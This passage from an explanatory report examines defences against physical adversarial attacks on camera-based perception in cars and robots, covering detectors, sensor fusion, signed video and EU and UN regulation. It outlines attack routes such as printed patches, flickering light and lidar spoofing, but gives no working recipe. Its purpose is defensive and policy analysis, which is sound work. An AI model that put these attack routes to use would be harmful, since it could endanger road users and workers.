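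A defence can also compare consecutive frames. If a pedestrian vanishes from an open road between two frames, that may be a sign of an attack. But a pattern that hides the person from the moment they come into view causes no sudden change, and an attack that hijacks a track keeps the bounding box's movement within the range the tracker accepts.

A system can also check its classifications against known facts. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes a method that combines evidence about a sign's shape and wording. A stop sign must be octagonal, and any sign with the word "stop" on it must be a stop sign. This makes it harder to trick the system into mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but it only works if the system detects the sign.

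### What false alarms cost

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 2,592,000 frames a day, so an attack detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean frames would raise about 2,592 false alarms a day. The first stage of AEGIS wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean images, which at the same frame rate would mean about 98,500 false rejections a day, or more than one a second. Liang and colleagues found no false alarms in 100 images, but the true rate could still be 3%, or nearly 78,000 false alarms a day.

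A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a low false-alarm rate. The figures in the table hold if the scores of clean and attacked frames follow two bell curves of equal width and the operator sets the threshold to allow 0.1% false alarms.

| AUROC | Attacked frames caught |
|---|---|
| 99.9% (best pairs of models) | 90% |
| 95% (adaptive attack on a pair) | 22% |
| 91.8% (AEGIS) | 13% |

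Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and neither study reports the share of attacks caught at such a low false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues report catching 99.9% of attacked images with one pair, but they don't say how many clean images the same threshold would flag.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur about once a year. In practice, a wet lens or an unusual vehicle can cause false alarms in many consecutive frames, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for three frames also takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres.

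Because attacks are rare, most alarms would still be false. Suppose a camera faces one five-second attack a year, and the system flags 90% of the attack's 150 frames. With 2,592 false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 7,000 would be real, and staff who had to check each one would soon ignore them.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

A printed pattern that hides a person from a camera model does not necessarily hide the person's shape from lidar. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the two sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent.

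| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Real obstacles missed | False obstacles reported |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| One sensor is enough | 0.01% | 1.99% |

If a system reports an obstacle only when both the camera and the lidar detect it, an attacker can hide an obstacle by fooling only the camera. If the system reports an obstacle when either sensor detects one, an attacker can create a false obstacle the same way. Many systems combine the data inside a neural network instead of using a fixed rule, so testers have to find out how much the network relies on each sensor. A network that gives the camera too much weight may produce the wrong result even when the lidar is right.

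The low figures in the table also depend on the two sensors' errors being independent, and an attacker can try to make both sensors fail at once. The survey by Wei and colleagues covers attacks on lidar that use lasers to add false points or hide real objects, and others that use 3D-printed shapes to mislead lidar models. Printed shapes often lose some of their effect because the lidar records only some points on their surface.

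An attacker could target the camera with a patch and the lidar with a laser, but would have to aim and time the laser correctly. A single object would be simpler, since its shape affects both the lidar points and the camera image, and the attacker can also colour its surface. A useful test of sensor fusion therefore has to attack both sensors together. Tests that attack only the camera show what happens when the lidar is working normally.

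Lidar cannot read signs. A map can supply the expected speed limit or stop sign, but it will miss temporary signs and roadworks.

### Changing how the camera collects light

Attacks that create stripes through a rolling shutter depend on the camera's timing. In the earlier example, a lamp with a two-millisecond cycle produced bands that repeated every 100 rows. If the camera delayed each frame by a random amount of up to two milliseconds, the bands would move by up to 100 rows, and the attacker could not choose where they fell.

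Random timing should make L-HAWK harder to carry out, because its laser stripe has to cover the printed patch. It should also disturb the attack on high-dynamic-range cameras, because that attack's pulses have to fall in the longer exposure. It would not stop an attacker whose pattern works wherever the bands fall, so an adaptive test would optimise the lamp's pattern over many random delays.

A longer exposure weakens the bands themselves. If the lamp's brightness varies as a smooth wave with period P, and each row collects light for a time T, the share of the flicker's contrast that remains is

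|sin(πT/P)| / (πT/P)

A longer exposure weakens a flickering-light attack by averaging out the flicker. If the light flickers on a two-millisecond cycle, 90% of its contrast remains in the image after an exposure of half a millisecond, but only 7% remains after nine milliseconds. The attacker can respond by slowing the flicker, although people can see it if it is slow enough. The longer exposure also has drawbacks for the camera. In daylight, it would need a darker filter to avoid overexposure, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 12 centimetres in nine milliseconds, which can blur nearby objects.

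Filters can block some attack signals before they reach the sensor. An infrared filter blocks light from infrared lamps but makes the camera less useful at night, and a filter on the power supply reduces interference arriving through the power cable. Neither filter stops an attack that uses a sticker or an ordinary projector, because the camera is recording a real pattern under steady light.

### Signing and encrypting video

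A camera can protect its video by attaching a short authentication code to every frame:

code = A(key, frame, frame number, time)

The function A produces a different code if any of its inputs changes, and nobody can calculate the right code without the secret key. The receiver recalculates the code and rejects the frame if the codes don't match. The frame number reveals missing or repeated frames, and the time reveals old footage and delays. Digital signatures do the same job, but the receiver doesn't need the secret key to check a frame.

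Encryption alone only hides the video. With some common methods, changing one encrypted bit changes the same bit of the decrypted picture, so an attacker can damage the image without seeing it. Authenticated encryption also detects changes.

Signing frames inside the camera would have stopped Wu and colleagues' cable attack, because their device altered the frames after they left the camera. Signing would also stop someone from removing pedestrians from roadside video as it crosses the network. However, an attacker who controls the receiving computer can alter a frame after the computer has checked its signature, so the check should happen as close to the model as possible.

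Signing cannot protect against anything that happens before the camera calculates the code. The camera will correctly sign a picture of an altered sign, a projected pattern, a sticker on its own lens or stripes caused by interference in its wiring. An attacker who removes a camera and extracts its key can also sign false frames, so each camera needs its own key, which the operator must be able to revoke.

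### Which defence covers which attack

The table matches the defences to three main routes. It assumes that each defence works as intended.

| Defence | Printed patterns and altered objects | Light or signals aimed at the camera | Altered video stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Patterns like those used in training | Only if training included similar effects | Small perturbations, but not removed objects |
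| Certified patch defence | One patch up to the assumed size | Only if the change stays within that size | Only if the change stays within that size |
| Comparing two models | If the models make different errors | If the models make different errors | Perturbations, but not consistent false scenes |
| Adding lidar | Hidden or false obstacles, but not wrong sign readings | Hidden or false obstacles, but not wrong sign readings | The same, if the lidar data are intact |
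| Random exposure timing | None | Flickering or pulsed light | None |
| Signed video | None | None | Changes between signing and checking |

Comparing the outputs of two models would not detect that a pedestrian had been removed from the video, because both models would receive the same footage of an empty crossing. Forensic detectors also failed to recognise such frames in tests by Hasan and colleagues. Signing the video or using a separate sensor would be more useful against this attack.

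### Slowing down or stopping when readings conflict

When a system detects a conflict, it still has to decide what to do. Boughdiri and colleagues describe a low-speed shuttle that slows down or stops if AEGIS is too uncertain about an image, and records the evidence. They did not test this response.

Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives the other sensors more time to resolve the conflict. If the conflict continues, the car can still pull over. Stopping at once in a motorway lane could itself cause an accident. A factory robot can usually stop safely unless it is holding something over a person.

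An attacker can exploit this caution by causing a conflict on purpose. They don't need to control what the model reports, so a crude pattern or a bright lamp may be enough. More sensitive attack detection also makes this easier. If warehouse robots pass a sticker 200 times a day and stop for 30 seconds each time, the warehouse loses 100 minutes of robot time a day. Signed video has the same weakness, because an attacker who corrupts every frame can make the receiver reject them all.

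Designers can limit the damage by requiring a conflict to last for several frames before the machine responds, letting a trusted independent sensor confirm that the path is clear, and restricting how long a single camera can keep the machine stopped. Each of these measures also makes it easier for an attacker to cause a collision. A robot that moves again after 30 seconds because its laser scanner reports a clear floor is safe only if the scanner covers the whole danger area.

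Anyone can already stop a cautious vehicle by putting a traffic cone in front of it, so being able to halt one car gives an attacker little new power. A pattern that people don't recognise as the cause of the stop is more troublesome, because staff can remove a cone in seconds but may restart a machine several times before they suspect a poster on the wall.

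## What standards and laws require

Safety engineers mostly deal with unintended faults, such as a worn relay or a broken wire. These faults occur at fairly stable rates, so engineers can measure the rates and set limits on them. For example, "performance level d" in ISO 13849-1, a common standard for machine control systems, requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, or about 114 years of continuous running.

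Security engineers deal with attackers who choose when and how to cause a failure. Attackers repeat whatever works, and anyone who posts a working pattern online can quickly make a rare failure common. Security engineers therefore assess how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do, because past failure rates are a poor guide to either.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose a factory camera misses a person in one of every 100,000 images. This average error rate is

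R = Σ p(x) · e(x)

where p(x) is how often situation x occurs in normal use, and e(x) is the chance that the camera misses the person in that situation. Suppose one situation is a person wearing a particular patterned jacket. It occurs in one image in a million, and the camera always misses the person. The jacket accounts for only a tenth of the average error rate, but the camera misses an attacker who wears it every time.

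The average limits the error rate in each situation, since e(x) can't exceed R / p(x). For the jacket, that limit is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A test on a million random images would have a 37% chance of never including the jacket. If an attacker calculates a pattern that nobody has worn before, p(x) is zero, and the average doesn't limit how often the pattern works.

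Adding a second identical camera doesn't help either, because the jacket would fool both.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and suggests backup systems. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate interference, and explicitly requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

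The article sets no minimum level and names no test. Manufacturers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but not how well it withstands attacks. A buyer could read that a camera detects 99% of people without learning whether patterned clothing can prevent detection. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research. *Article 15*, a checklist by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls for written reports of robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". Such reports are a sensible way to show compliance, but Article 15 of the Act doesn't require them, and tests in rain or poor light don't measure resistance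 to attacks.

Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in certain regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the article because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many older systems will remain exempt after those dates. If a company has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption could discourage repairs, because a manufacturer that retrains a vision model to remove a weakness would have to meet all the requirements if the retraining counts as a significant change.

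The Digital Omnibus also clarifies what counts as a safety component. A camera that stops a robot when someone comes near would qualify, but the law excludes AI used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety, which would rule out a camera that only checks for misprinted logos.

Article 15 does not directly bind carmakers, and since July 2026 it no longer directly covers industrial machinery either. EU lawmakers have to write corresponding requirements into the separate laws for cars and machinery.

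### Machinery

A 2006 directive covers machines sold in the EU today. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it from January 2027. Two of the regulation's requirements are relevant to attacks on cameras.

The first requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software. This could cover malicious code that alters frames before they reach the model. It fits a sticker poorly, because a sticker changes the scene, not the software, so the machine would log nothing unusual.

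The second requirement is broader. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. An attack with a printed patch could fall under this wording. Researchers have already used a patch to make a robot arm grip a person's hand, so the maker of a similar robot would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable.

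However, the manufacturer decides what to protect against through a risk assessment, and the Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Failure records can provide the probability for a worn relay, but no such records exist for a printed patch, and a manufacturer could treat their absence as proof that the risk is negligible.

An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear whether this includes a model that the manufacturer trains once and then leaves unchanged, like most of the models in the earlier experiments. The regulation's introduction excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only for certain automated functions. A fixed neural network no longer learns, but it may not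 count as programmed in this sense because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote.

If the rule excludes fixed models, it leaves out systems that are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because a model that stops learning keeps the weaknesses it acquired in training. Devices that detect people also appear on a second list in the regulation, but manufacturers can assess products on that list themselves if they follow European standards covering all the relevant requirements.

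The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, including those of Article 15 of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation will then be the main legal framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

National authorities must also evaluate a machine already on sale if they have good reason to believe it is dangerous, according to the consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex. They can require changes or a withdrawal even if the machine meets every listed requirement. A convincing public demonstration of an attack might therefore lead to an evaluation.

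### Connected products

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device, including many cameras. Manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, test their products' security regularly, and protect data from unauthorised changes. These requirements favour signed video and secure updates, but the act sets no specific test for resistance to perturbations.

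Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Prighter's *Entry into force and application* (2025). Manufacturers' duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting began on 11 September 2026. That duty would clearly cover someone breaking into a camera's video stream, but it is less clear whether it would cover a shirt that hides its wearer from the camera's model.

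A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, which name adversarial examples. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must cover those requirements. The separate requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply, as Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) shows. The danger is that a manufacturer documents its encryption and software updates thoroughly but says little about misleading images, and nobody objects.

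### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 comes closest to requiring attack tests on cars. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it. A national approval authority checks how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity, and then whether the vehicle type is protected. The manufacturer must assess the risks and test its protective measures, and the authority or its technical service must test a sample of those measures.

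The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet near a gearbox sensor rather than a sticker on a road sign. An authority could ask for tests with altered signs, but the regulation doesn't specify any such tests.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to assess cybersecurity risks in vehicles. One of its methods rates an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, opportunity and knowledge of the target system it needs. An adversarial pattern for a road sign may take an expert weeks to design, but anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a sign in minutes. The rating would therefore have to change as soon as someone published a working pattern.

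Another method in the standard rates an attack's feasibility by the access it requires, from remote network access (most feasible) to physical access (least feasible). The method is a poor fit for sticker attacks, because an attacker can put a sticker on a public road sign without touching the car or connecting to it.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken, such as a vision system misreading a sign because of low sun or mud. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a sticker designed to make the system misread the sign falls under ISO/SAE 21434. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume that the other has tested altered signs.

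ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Manufacturers who follow it build a reasoned case, with evidence, that the AI is safe enough. It is a provisional specification, not yet a full international standard, and sets no pass mark for resistance to adversarial attacks.

### Industrial plants

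IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It requires operators to divide a plant into zones, assess the risk to each, and assign it one of four security levels. The lowest protects against accidental misuse and the highest against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

The series also requires control systems to check the syntax and content of their inputs. For example, a system can reject a temperature reading outside the possible range. A perturbed image has the right size and format, and every pixel value is valid, so a simple check like this would accept it. Suppliers must also run security tests, including attempts to break in, but the series does not prescribe tests with misleading images.

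In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to make sure equipment can fail safely when the AI is wrong. These measures are useful against attacks on cameras even if nobody knows which pattern an attacker will use, but the guidance is voluntary.

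### What each document demands

None of these laws, standards and guides prescribes a specific test against perturbations with a pass mark.

| Document | What it demands | Who checks | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A general level of robustness, and measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | The manufacturer, or a notified body for some systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
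| Machinery Regulation | A risk assessment and protection against foreseeable attacks | The manufacturer, or a notified body for some products | Applies from January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A risk assessment and general security tests | The manufacturer, or a notified body for some products | Some duties apply; the rest from December 2027 |
| UN Regulation 155 | A risk assessment and tests of the chosen protections | The approval authority or its technical service | Applies in countries that have adopted it |
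| ISO/SAE 21434 | A risk assessment and checks of the protections | The company or outside auditors | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis and tests of unintended hazards | The company or outside assessors | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A reasoned case that the AI is safe enough | The company or outside assessors | Voluntary |
| IEC 62443 | A risk assessment and general security tests | The company or a certification body | Voluntary |
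| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Advice on risk and safe failure | Nobody | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A taxonomy and advice on defences | Nobody | Voluntary |

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) gives testers a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by their goal, by what the attacker knows and can change, and by whether they occur during training or use. It calls attacks on a model in use "evasion" attacks. It warns that current defences have serious limits, such as the difficulty of extending mathematical proofs of robustness to large models. So a manufacturer can't meet a general duty of robustness just by choosing a defence from NIST's list.

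### The case for and against compulsory physical tests

The best argument for compulsory tests is that outsiders can't predict how a commercial model will respond when its design is secret. When researchers tested adversarial patterns on four production cars, published success rates were a poor guide to which patterns would fool the cars. A manufacturer or an authority could observe a product's response directly by putting altered objects in front of it.

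Such tests need not take very long. If an attack fails in all 59 of 59 independent passes, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 5%. Testing six patterns this way in three lighting conditions would take 1,062 passes, or about 89 hours on a test track at five minutes per pass.

Choosing the patterns is difficult. The 1,062 passes would show how the car responds to those six patterns, but not to new ones an attacker designs. If the patterns were public, a manufacturer could train its model to recognise them and pass the test without making the car much safer. Crash tests also use only a few fixed situations, but they don't involve an attacker looking for the car's weakest part.

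An adaptive test avoids this problem, but it needs skilled testers and probably access to the manufacturer's model. Two good teams might get different results because one found a better attack, and a regulator would struggle to ban a product on that basis. Testers would also have to agree on distances, lighting and speed, and on whether a failure means missing a sign in one frame, missing it entirely or causing the car to act wrongly. A weak test with an official pass mark could be worse than no test if buyers took it as proof of safety.

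These objections apply more to setting a pass mark than to testing itself. Regulators could require manufacturers to run physical attack tests and report the results without setting a minimum score. Manufacturers could report results for whole encounters, include ordinary patterns of the same size for comparison, and state what the attacker knew. Testers could keep some patterns secret and change them regularly.

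The Digital Omnibus already allows EU countries to authorise real-world tests that check AI in products such as cars and machinery against the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. The results would also help the Commission develop the benchmarks it is supposed to encourage. Publishing every detail immediately would show attackers which products to target, so regulators might receive the full results first and release them after the manufacturer has had time to fix the weakness.
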